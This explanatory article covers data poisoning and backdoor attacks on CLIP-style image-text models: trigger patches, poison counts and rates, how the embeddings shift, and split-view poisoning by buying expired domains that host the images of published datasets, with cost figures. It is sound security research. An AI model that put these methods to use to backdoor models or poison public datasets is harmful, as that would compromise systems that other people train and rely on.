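# Evaluating Data Poisoning of CLIP-Style Image-Text Models at Web-Scale Poison Rates

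## What is a CLIP-style model, and what does it mean to poison one?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a method for training neural networks to match images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained a model on about 400 million pairs of images and captions from the public internet. The captions took the place of hand-made labels, and the trained model could sort images into categories without labeled examples of those categories. A CLIP-style model is any model trained the same way, including the many that researchers have trained with the open-source version, OpenCLIP.

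In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model later misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker cannot change the training code or the finished model. CLIP-style models are vulnerable because their image-text pairs come from web pages, which almost anyone can publish, and no human reviews the pairs before training. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on models that learn from images and text together. They found that a few hundred planted pairs among millions could be enough.

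### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Because both encoders map to the same space, the model can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

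Training starts from random encoders. At each step the training program draws a batch of N pairs and computes all N² similarities between the images and the captions. Only N of these belong to true pairs, and the rest serve as examples of mismatches. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
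$$

Here I_j is the embedding of the j-th image, T_j is the embedding of its caption, and τ is the temperature, a positive number learned during training. A small τ magnifies differences in similarity.

The first sum runs over the images. For the j-th image, the fraction takes its total match with all captions in the batch and gives the share that belongs to its own caption, between 0 and 1. A share of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows without limit as the share approaches 0. The second sum does the same for each caption across all the images, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". Raising a numerator pulls a true pair together, and shrinking the other terms of the denominator pushes mismatched images and captions apart.

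Consider a batch of three pairs with these invented similarities, and τ = 0.1:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| car photo | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| banana photo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the dog photo, dividing by τ gives 5, 2 and 1, and the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The photo's own caption gets 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94 of the total, so its loss is −ln 0.94, or about 0.07. For the car and banana photos, the correct caption's share is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Down the columns, the correct images' shares for the three captions are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.91, and the losses are 0.09, 0.17 and 0.09. The overall loss is the average of these six losses, about 0.13. If the encoder could not tell the pairs apart, every share would be one third and the overall loss would be ln 3, about 1.10.

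Real batches are larger. Carlini and Terzis used 1,024 pairs, so each image competed with 1,023 wrong captions at every step.

### From embeddings to class labels

This training uses no predefined classes, so to classify images, a user can write one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a banana", and embed each with the text encoder. The model then assigns a new image to the class whose sentence has the most similar embedding. This is called zero-shot classification, and it needs no labeled images or further training. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 classes, so each image has 1,000 candidate labels. If the captions in the toy batch were the class prompts, the dog photo would score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and be classified as a dog. The prediction depends only on which score is highest, not on the margin. Radford and colleagues also used 80 different templates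 per class and combined the results, which makes the prediction less sensitive to the wording of any one prompt.

A linear probe uses only the image encoder. The user freezes the encoder, runs labeled images through it and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings, with one weight vector per class. The arithmetic at test time is nearly the same as before, with an inner product computed for each class and the highest one chosen, but the weights now come from labeled images instead of sentences.

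That difference matters to an attacker who has tied an image to the word "banana". Under zero-shot classification, the image only has to lie closer to the banana sentence than to 999 others. A linear probe doesn't use that sentence, so the image has to land on the banana side of a boundary learned from correctly labeled photos. This may be why the two classifiers can disagree. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis fitted probes on 50,000 ImageNet images and found that attacks on a single image fooled both kinds of classifier or neither. They also found, without settling on a reason, that a model with a backdoor could be vulnerable under zero-shot classification but not under a probe.

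### A dog with a patch, captioned as a banana

Take another photo of a dog, paste a small checkerboard into the corner, and give it the caption "a photo of a banana". If an attacker gets this into the training set, it is a poisoned pair: an image-caption pair placed there to change the model's behavior. The checkerboard is the trigger. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments it measured 16 by 16 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, about half a percent of the area. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give the general form as

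$$
x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x
$$

where x is the original image, Δ the trigger pattern, and m a mask that determines, pixel by pixel, how much of the trigger replaces the original. A trigger can also be a faint second picture blended over the whole image, or a slight warping of it.

If we replace the banana photo in the toy batch with the patched dog and leave the captions unchanged, a model that has learned nothing about the patch still treats the picture as a dog. The picture's similarities to the three captions are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with the lowest for its own caption, the banana one. That caption's share is only 0.017, which gives a loss term of 4.07. The banana caption matches all three images equally badly, so its loss term is 1.10. The batch loss rises from 0.13 to 1.06, and the poisoned pair's two terms make up about four-fifths of it. Training can therefore reduce this loss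 most by making the patched dog and the banana caption more similar. Elsewhere in the data, thousands of ordinary dog photos with truthful captions counteract any general link between dogs and bananas, but nothing counteracts a link between the checkerboard and bananas.

A backdoor attack exploits this. The attacker adds a trigger patch to many different photos and pairs them with captions from a caption set, a collection of sentences that name the target class. If the attack works, the trained model assigns any image with the patch to that class. For example, if the target class is banana, the model classifies patched photos of a truck and a cathedral as bananas. Without the patch, it classifies both photos as usual.

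Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks a single image, such as a photo of a dog, and plants copies of it with various banana captions. The attacker wants the model to label that photo a banana and still label every other dog correctly. This goal is narrower, and achieving it took far fewer poisoned pairs in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.

In a clean-label attack, which Bansal and colleagues call "label-consistent", the attacker puts the trigger only on images whose captions already name the target. The patched picture shows a real banana, so a person who checked captions against images would find nothing wrong except the patch, whereas the patched dog captioned as a banana is an obvious mismatch. At test time, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of anything, as in any other backdoor attack.

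The banana example comes from the research literature. Bansal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both used banana as the target class, and it is still the default in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Two numbers for every attack

An attack that ruined the model would be easy to notice, so researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmodified test images. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

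For the banana backdoor, the calculation runs as follows. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. Set aside the 50 bananas, put the patch on the other 49,950, and count how many the model calls bananas. If it is 49,451, the ASR is 99%. Bansal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both leave out the target class in this way, since a patched banana that comes out as a banana is no evidence of an attack. (Other details of the calculation are in dispute.)

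In 2023, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on about 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned with a patch, and measured a clean accuracy of 19.06% and an ASR of 99.94%. In 2025, Huang and colleagues got 17.0% and 100% with far fewer poisoned pairs. The small training set explains these low clean accuracies better than the poison does, since none of the models that Carlini and Terzis attacked had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy.

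Targeted poisoning attacks only one image, which a single model either misclassifies or doesn't. Carlini and Terzis therefore trained 32 models and reported the fraction that misclassified the chosen image. An ASR of 40% for targeted poisoning means that the attack works in 40% of attempts, whereas for a backdoor it can mean that one model fails on 40% of patched images.

### Poison count, poison rate and the datasets

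The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs in the training set. The poison rate is that count divided by the total number of pairs. For example, 300 poisoned pairs in a training set of 3 million is a poison rate of 0.01%.

On a single dataset the two carry the same information. They come apart once the dataset grows, and most of the published experiments use datasets far smaller than the one behind the original CLIP. Four names recur:

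- CC3M (Conceptual Captions) has 3,318,333 training pairs. Its makers at Google took images and their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image, and filtered and cleaned them heavily.
- CC12M has 12,423,374 pairs. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, built it by loosening the CC3M filters, and accepted noisier captions in return.
- YFCC15M is a subset of about 15 million pairs from a collection of 100 million Flickr photos and videos. Two different versions share the name. OpenAI's has 14,829,396 images, according to the data note copied in Hugging Face's *The YFCC100M Subset*. A later one, made for a model named DeCLIP, has 15,388,848 pairs, and *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) found that it yields better zero-shot accuracy.
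- LAION-400M has 413 million pairs, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, collected from a public crawl of the web. They used CLIP itself as a filter and dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3.

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, most attempts to replicate CLIP use open web-scale datasets instead, most commonly LAION's.

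| Dataset | Pairs | Rate if 300 are poisoned | Count at a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 0.009% | 332 |
| CC12M | 12.4 million | 0.0024% | 1,242 |
| YFCC15M (OpenAI's version) | 14.8 million | 0.0020% | 1,483 |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | 0.00007% | 41,300 |

An attack that needs 300 poisoned pairs regardless of dataset size is a very different threat from one that needs 0.01% of the dataset. At LAION's scale, the second attack needs more than 100 times as many pairs.

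Nominal sizes also overstate how much data researchers train on, because these datasets are distributed as lists of links, some of which no longer work. Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, and the experiments in *LiT* (2021) used 10 million of CC12M's. Three hundred poisoned pairs among 2.3 million is a poison rate of 0.013%.

The count also doesn't measure how often the model trains on poisoned pairs. Each appearance of a poisoned pair in a training batch is one exposure. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, so 300 poisoned pairs gave 9,000 exposures. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs, so their 1,500 pairs gave 96,000.

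### Poison from the start, or poison added later

In pretraining poisoning, the model trains from scratch on data that includes the poisoned pairs. This setting corresponds to an attacker who plants pairs on the web and waits for someone to collect them. Studying it takes a lot of compute. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one CC3M model and about 600 to train one YFCC model.

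Fine-tuning poisoning takes a clean, trained model and trains it further on data that contains poisoned pairs. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes typical experiments, which fine-tuned CLIP models for ten epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them poisoned with banana captions. The poisoned pairs make up 0.3% of the fine-tuning set, but they would be less than 0.0004% of the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. Neither figure is directly comparable to a pretraining poison rate of 0.01%, because fine-tuning applies the poison in a higher concentration and at the very end of training, though to a model that has already learned what dogs and bananas look like.

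Huang and colleagues also distinguish attackers who only supply data from those who control the training as well and publish the finished model for others to download. The second group can do more because they can change the loss as well as the data.

It is not always obvious whether an experiment poisons pretraining or fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues describe a pretraining attack using CC3M with a poison rate of 0.5%. But their clean model reaches 59.69% accuracy on ImageNet after ten epochs at a very low learning rate, while Bansal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues got 17 to 19% with the same type of image encoder. Training on CC3M alone almost certainly cannot produce 59.69%. Chen and colleagues probably started from a pretrained CLIP, which would make 0.5% a fine-tuning poison rate.

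## How can a few hundred pairs among millions control the model?

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models from scratch on CC3M with poisoned pairs mixed in. The models paired a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 30 million parameters, with a small Transformer text encoder. Each run used batches of 1,024 pairs and lasted up to 30 epochs, ending early if performance on held-out data stopped improving. The attack only added pairs to the dataset, and they described it as a direct adaptation of older attacks on ordinary image classifiers, with one complication.

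### Making the image encoder move

A supervised classifier learns from pictures with fixed labels. If an attacker labels a dog photo as a banana, the classifier can fit that example only by changing how it processes the photo. A CLIP-style model can fit a mismatched pair in more ways, because its loss depends on the similarity between the image and caption embeddings, and training can change both. It can move the dog photo's embedding toward the banana caption's, move the caption's embedding toward the photo's, or do both.

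The gradient makes this concrete. Take the loss term ℓ for one image with embedding I. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, training pushes the embedding in the direction

$$
-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial I}=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(T_{\text{own}}-\sum_k p_k T_k\right)
$$

where T_own is the embedding of the image's own caption and p_k is the share of the image's total match that goes to the k-th caption in the batch. The image moves toward its own caption and away from the captions that currently match it best. The other half of the loss has the same form with images and captions exchanged, so it pushes the caption toward the image by the same rule.

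The attacker needs training to move the image's embedding. If training moves only the embedding of one odd caption, the image will still be closest to "a photo of a dog" at test time. Carlini and Terzis therefore used a diverse set of captions. If one image appears with 100 different banana captions, each epoch pushes its embedding 100 times toward roughly the same region, while each caption's embedding is pushed toward the image only once. They argued that it is simpler for the model to change the embedding of one image than the embeddings of 100 sentences.

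Carlini and Terzis built caption sets in two ways. First, they searched the training data for captions containing the target word. For "basketball", this finds a caption about a player attempting a dunk, but also one about a hoop outside a country house with no ball. Second, they used OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, which assumes that the attacker knows how users will query the model. The templates didn't raise the success rate by a statistically significant amount, but they halved its variance. For backdoors, they used only captions from the training data.

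The case for diversity is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and their own results suggest that a little diversity may be enough. An attack with three poisoned pairs has at most three captions, yet such attacks often worked, as described below. Another reason the image embedding moves may be that clean data hold the text embeddings in place. CC3M contains at least 1,500 images whose captions truthfully mention bananas, since Bansal and colleagues added their trigger to that many for a clean-label attack. Moving the word "banana" toward a dog photo would raise the loss on all of those pairs, whereas moving one dog photo toward "banana" has very little effect on the loss for other pairs.

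The closest experimental test is a fine-tuning study. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tried to corrupt an image search by fine-tuning OpenAI's trained CLIP on a dataset in which 125 pairs, or 0.08%, matched captions about sheep with photos of airplanes. When both encoders could change, 94% of test queries about sheep returned an airplane among the top ten results, compared with 3% for the original model. The figure was 92% with the text encoder frozen and 91% with the image encoder frozen. An attack can therefore succeed by changing either encoder alone, which the caption-set argument assumes. When both could change, poisoning altered the image embeddings more than the text embeddings.

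That preference may not hold for models trained from scratch. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on COCO, a dataset with several captions per image, and found that the text encoder memorized training examples more than the image encoder did. An attacker who wants to change the image encoder therefore has some reason to worry that the model will store the false link in the text encoder instead.

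*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a backdoor in the text encoder that is meant to make any query containing a trigger text retrieve images of a target class. The attacker adds the trigger to captions about many unrelated subjects and pairs each caption with an image from the target class. Because the captions have little in common except the trigger, the model learns to associate the trigger with those images. Image backdoors work on the same principle.

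### Three pairs for one image, hundreds for a backdoor

For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis picked a random photo from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class as its false label, then planted up to 512 poisoned pairs. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, zero-shot classification assigned the photo to the attacker's class 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 classes. Over 30 epochs, three pairs amount to 90 exposures. An earlier version of their paper counted an attack as successful if the false label was among the model's top five guesses. By that looser standard, two pairs succeeded 60% of the time.

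Backdoors took more compute to study because Carlini and Terzis could test only one per model, whereas they could test several targeted attacks in the same model. They trained 32 models for each poison rate, which took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. They put the patch in the upper left corner of the image in training and at test time, and tried 150, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs. (Their text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but 150 pairs in 3 million is 0.005%.) With 300 pairs, a rate of 0.01%, the zero-shot ASR was about 50%. Later experiments reported higher ASRs with similar or smaller amounts of poison. Bansal and colleagues reported 95% with 75 pairs in 2023, and Huang and colleagues reported 100% at a rate of 0.01% in 2025.

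The backdoor thus needs about 100 times as many pairs as the other attack for a roughly even chance of success. This is partly because a backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen, so the model must learn to respond to the patch regardless of what surrounds it.

### The size and position of the patch

Varying the patch itself required too many configurations for Carlini and Terzis to train 32 models for each. They instead trained eight models per setting and replaced ASR with a z-score, which measures how similar triggered images become to one another. The results on patch size and position are therefore only indirect evidence of how many triggered images would be classified as the target.

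In tests with 75 poisoned pairs, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect. The attack began to work at 4 by 4 pixels, or 0.03% of the image, and grew significantly stronger up to 16 by 16, the half a percent of the image that most later studies copied. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and at 32 by 32 the effect may even have declined. An attacker therefore gains little from making the trigger more conspicuous than a 16 by 16 patch.

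Carlini and Terzis compared a patch that always sat in the upper left corner with one placed at random. They expected the fixed position to be easier to learn, and with 75 pairs the fixed patch did give a higher z-score, 2.5 against nearly zero for the random one. Adding more pairs helped the fixed-position attack only a little but made the random-position attack far stronger, and it then worked wherever the patch appeared at test time. The random patch overtook the fixed one at around 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset. A plausible reason is that a model can learn "checkerboard in this corner" from a few examples, whereas learning to recognize a checkerboard anywhere takes more examples but produces a more general detector.

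The crossover point is unlikely to be constant. Bansal and colleagues placed their patches at random and still reached an ASR of 95% with 75 pairs, although random placement had failed at that count for Carlini and Terzis. Bansal and colleagues used a patch of random noise instead of a checkerboard, and they trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128, which gave the model about 17 times as many updates. Either difference could have affected the result. Anyone who cites 300 pairs as the threshold for random placement should also cite the training schedule.

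### Where the comparison with 1% comes from

These numbers surprised researchers because attacks on supervised classifiers seemed to need far more poison. Carlini and Terzis put the usual requirement at about 1% of the training data, which is 100 times higher than a rate of 0.01%. Huang and colleagues put it at 1 to 10%. One percent of OpenAI's 400 million pairs would be 4 million, which no attacker could easily plant.

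*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) gives the 1% figure specifically for clean-label attacks, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. Attackers of supervised datasets have reason to keep the true labels because people check them, but doing so makes the attack harder. If a patched photo of a banana is labeled "banana", a classifier can predict the label from the fruit, so training does little to tie the label to the patch. When nobody reviews the captions, the attacker can put the patch on a photo of a dog and caption it "banana", so that only the patch predicts the caption.

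Some of the gap therefore comes from what the attacker is allowed to do. In Huang and colleagues' results, a clean-label patch attack on CLIP reached 95% success at a poison rate of 0.07%, while an attack with false captions reached 100% at 0.01%. That sevenfold difference in poison rate is substantial, but it doesn't account for a factor of 100.

Dataset size may account for much of the rest. Researchers often test supervised attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so a 1% poison rate means 500 poisoned images, a count similar to 300 pairs. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments with smaller datasets, success also followed the poison count more closely than the rate. CLIP may therefore be no easier to poison with a given number of images than a supervised classifier, even though that number is a much smaller fraction of its training set.

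### Does the model simply memorize the poison?

Carlini and Terzis attributed the lasting effect of 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million to overfitting. Neural networks fit their training data more closely than new data, and the gap is wider for contrastive models like CLIP than for supervised classifiers. A model that strongly tends to fit individual training pairs will also fit the false ones.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this, though they weren't studying attacks. They measured how well a pair's image and caption match each other, relative to unrelated images and texts, in a model trained with the pair and in one trained without it. They defined the pair's memorization as the difference between the two. They then shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs they were tracking. The shuffled pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, and the intact ones 0.440. In a model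 trained with no shuffled captions, the average was 0.438, so the false captions barely affected memorization of the intact pairs. Similarly, a successful poisoning attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found that badly captioned and difficult pairs were the most memorized even when the model saw every pair only once. This matters for web-scale training, where a model may make few passes over the data. However, their main experiments used COCO, which is much smaller and cleaner than web data, and their false captions were random, while an attacker's all point to one class.

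Memorization explains targeted poisoning better than it explains backdoors. If a model only stored 300 patched photos and their captions, the patch would have no effect on a photo the model had never seen. In a backdoored model, the patch works on almost any photo. The model has generalized from the poisoned pairs, so an explanation of backdoors also has to cover why it generalizes from the patch.

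### A pattern with no competition

The simplest explanation is that the patch is the only feature in the poisoned images that predicts their captions, and almost nothing in the clean data counteracts that link, as with the patched dog in the previous section. Bansal and colleagues call the learned association between trigger and target a "spurious co-occurrence."

A pair like this has an outsized effect because the gradient pulls an image toward its own caption with a force proportional to one minus the share that the caption already has. In the earlier three-pair example, one minus the share is 0.06 for the clean dog photo and 0.98 for the patched dog captioned as a banana, so the pull on the patched dog is about 15 times as strong.

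This advantage takes time to appear. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman observed that early in training, the similarity of clean pairs rises quickly while that of poisoned pairs lags behind. Clean pairs from the same category push the model in similar directions, so their effects add up, but few other pairs push in the same direction as a poisoned pair. In one run, the researchers planted 15 copies of a deer photo with captions about trucks, then found the closest caption to each image in a large random pool. Clean images mostly matched captions from their own category, while the deer photo matched captions about something other than trucks. The researchers were training with their own defense, which may have slowed the poison. But the result is consistent with the model learning the common categories first and the false link later, once the clean pairs no longer change it much.

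A low poison rate may even help the attacker in one respect, because poisoned pairs seldom share a batch. The loss treats every other pair in the batch as a mismatch, so two poisoned pairs in one batch would push each patched image away from the other's banana caption. To explain why triggered images stand out as outliers, Huang and colleagues calculated that if a batch of 1,024 contains one poisoned pair and the poison rate is 0.01%, the chance that all the others are clean is 0.9999 to the power of 1,023, or about 90%. At 1%, a batch would contain about ten poisoned pairs, and their effects would partly cancel out.

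Huang and colleagues also found what looks like an accidental backdoor. CC3M contains 798 near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", about 0.03% of the pairs they could download. They used optimization to search for a pattern that would make a model assign other images to this caption. When pasted onto ImageNet photos, the pattern recovered from their own model worked 92% of the time, and one from a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M worked 99% of the time. If the repeated pictures are the cause, a link can form in the image encoder with a single repeated caption, which is further evidence that the caption set need not be very diverse. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because this kind of search can also find adversarial patterns that exploit a model's general weaknesses and are unrelated to the repeated pictures.

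None of this isolates the lack of competition as the cause. A direct test would add clean pairs in which the same checkerboard appears with ordinary captions, and measure how many more poisoned pairs the attack then needs. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses as its trigger an ordinary visual concept that some images already contain, rather than an added pattern, so clean images of the same concept could compete with the poison. But the attacker in that paper controls the whole training process, so the results are a poor guide to how many planted pairs such a trigger would need on the web.

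### Where triggered images end up

Whatever the cause, two groups have measured a large effect on the embeddings. Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet photos and made a triggered copy of each. The trigger was faint random noise mixed into the whole picture at 20% strength, rather than a patch. They measured the distance between the embeddings of each photo and its copy as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for embeddings that point the same way to 4 for opposite ones. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned model.

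Converted back, those distances are cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19. A clean model treats the noisy copy as nearly the same picture. For the poisoned model the two have little in common. Carlini and Terzis found that two unrelated photos have a similarity of about 0.1 in their model, so adding the trigger changes a photo's embedding almost as much as replacing it with a different photo would. (The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough.)

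The embeddings of triggered images also move toward one another. In a model that Carlini and Terzis had backdoored at a rate of 0.01%, any two images with the patch had a similarity of about 0.78, whatever they showed. A backdoor works on so many different pictures because the image encoder gives them all nearly the same embedding. If that embedding is closest to the banana sentence, the model classifies them all as bananas.

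These measurements of a backdoor after training confirm that the image encoder changed in the way the attacker needs, but they don't explain why so few pairs were enough.

Bansal and colleagues found that the triggered images were separate from the photos of real bananas. Clean banana photos stayed with the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones, which is a similarity of only 0.25. The loss allows this because it compares images only with captions. Two images that each have a similarity of 0.4 to the same caption can still be at right angles to each other. The poisoned model has therefore learned to link patched dogs to the word "banana" without representing them as similar to real bananas.

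Image-only contrastive learning, where a model learns by comparing altered copies of pictures without captions, seems to behave differently from CLIP. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) examined such models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found that poisoned images overlapped heavily with images of the target class. The two groups were easier to separate in supervised classifiers, and several existing defenses rely on that separation. Bansal and colleagues' evidence suggests that a backdoored CLIP model is closer to the supervised case, so a defender who looks for a separate cluster of triggered images has a reasonable chance of finding one.

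## How much of a web-scale dataset could an attacker control?

A few hundred poisoned pairs can control a model only if they get into its training set. An attacker who posts them on a new web page can't be sure that a crawler will collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described a more dependable route, which is to poison datasets that others have already published. They measured how much of each dataset an attacker could have taken over, and at what price.

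### Why a published dataset can still change

Most large image-text datasets pair each caption with the web address of an image instead of including the image itself, because of storage costs, privacy concerns or copyright. Each user runs a program to download the images. The captions are fixed when the dataset is made, but the images are whatever the web servers return on the day of the download, which may be years later.

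Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a copy they downloaded in August 2022. Of about 408 million images, 183 million had changed at least slightly, though most of the changes were not malicious.

Whoever controls a domain decides what its addresses return. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then put a different picture at an address still on the dataset's list, and everyone who later downloads the dataset gets that picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and later users see different images at the same address. The makers don't check the new picture, because the swap happens after they filter the pairs.

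The attack has no effect on copies that people downloaded earlier. It also needs a public list of addresses, which the original CLIP's training data lacks.

Old lists are still in use. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year from August 2022. Using a strict definition of a full download, they counted at least 29 a month for CC3M and 10 for LAION-400M. Carlini (2023) reports more than 33 a month for CC12M in slides also titled *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*.

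### What $1,000 could buy

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset in May and August 2022 to estimate how much of the data an attacker could control. They counted a domain as expired if none of four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that cost least per image.

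The table shows how many image-text pairs would be poisoned at a rate of 0.01% for four dataset sizes, and lists the closest dataset in the study next to each count.

| Dataset size | 0.01% in pairs | Closest dataset in the study | Pairs for $1,000 | Pairs on all expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 300 | CC3M | at least 2,600 (0.08%) | 34,000 (1.04%) |
| 15 million | 1,500 | CC12M | at least 14,000 (0.12%) | 143,000 (1.19%) |
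| 400 million | 40,000 | LAION-400M | at least 204,000 (0.05%) | 2.9 million (0.71%) |
| 5 billion | 500,000 | LAION-5B, in three parts | at least 940,000 (0.016%) for $3,000 | 24 million (0.41%) |

The table lists $3,000 for LAION-5B, a 5.9-billion-pair successor to LAION-400M. This is the sum of the prices of its three parts, which Carlini and colleagues calculated separately. A buyer might pay less, since one domain can host images from more than one part. CC12M stands in for YFCC15M, which the study didn't cover. The Flickr collection behind YFCC15M is available as a central copy of the images, so buying an expired domain would not change it.

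In every row, an attacker could obtain more than 0.01% of the dataset, about twice that share for LAION-5B and nearly ten times for CC12M. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones can be exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, which has 747 million pairs, on the day it was released, 30 August 2022. An attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because the makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data and some of the earliest domains had expired in the meantime.

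The study's table is the better source for the shares. The text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which doesn't match the table and seems to be left over from an earlier version that assumed a $10,000 budget. The shares are also several years old. Domains keep expiring, and other buyers purchase some of them, so the current figures could be higher or lower.

### Sixty dollars or ten?

Later papers give two prices for controlling 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. Carlini and colleagues calculated one of them, $60, from the prices Google Domains listed in July 2023. This is a yearly cost, because the buyer has to keep renewing the domains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) correctly quotes it as about $60 for LAION-400M.

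It is less certain that $60 is enough to control 0.01% of every dataset. Carlini and colleagues write in one place that it is, but they mention only LAION-400M and COYO-700M in their abstract and write "often" in a figure caption. For the English part of LAION-5B, their table lists only "at least 0.01%" for $1,000. If $60 bought that much, $1,000 should buy noticeably more.

Huang and colleagues put the price at "as little as $10" and credit the same study, but that figure doesn't appear in its text. It may come from the price of one ordinary domain, which is roughly $10 a year. For $10 to be enough for LAION-400M, that one domain would have to host about 40,000 of the listed images, but the dataset's 5.6 million domains host an average of 73 each. The figure to cite is therefore $60, with its date and the datasets it applies to.

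### The captions stay fixed

An attacker who controls 40,000 images by buying domains would have fewer than 40,000 useful poisoned pairs. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the attacker chose the captions, but someone who buys a domain has to take the captions already on the list, and only those that name the target class are useful. The buyer isn't limited to a clean-label attack, because they can still replace the photo for a banana caption with a patched photo of a dog.

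CC3M has at least 1,500 banana captions, or about one in 2,200. At that frequency, the 2,600 CC3M pairs that $1,000 buys would include about one banana caption. All 2.9 million LAION-400M images on expired domains, including those not for sale, would include about 1,300, which is a poison rate of 0.0003% rather than 0.01%.

The true number of banana captions may be higher. An attacker could also look for domains that specialize in the target subject, or pick a target class that captions mention more often. But for an ordinary class, the share of the dataset an attacker could use as poison is much smaller than the share they could buy. Carlini and colleagues compared the share an attacker could buy with the 0.01% that earlier attacks required, which makes a backdoor through expired domains look easier than it probably is.

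Targeted poisoning is a different matter, because it needs far fewer pairs.

### One model trained on swapped images

Carlini and colleagues tested targeted poisoning with fixed captions at full scale. They picked ten ImageNet classes, such as apple, that captions on cheap expired domains mentioned at least 1,000 times. For each class, they replaced the images in 1,000 of these image-caption pairs with a single unrelated image. They changed only their own copy of LAION-400M, but every pair they altered came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

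The researchers used a second set of ten harmless images to try to trigger the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compares CLIP embeddings with a list of unsafe concepts. The researchers paired each image with 1,000 captions labeled unsafe in LAION's metadata.

To save compute, all twenty attacks were run in one model, which was trained for 32 epochs. Each attack poisoned 0.00025% of the dataset (an appendix misprints this as 0.000025%), and the model saw its poisoned pairs 32,000 times in total. Together, the attacks used 20,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.005% of the dataset. The model assigned six of the ten images in the first set to the attacker's class, and the filter flagged nine of the ten in the second set.

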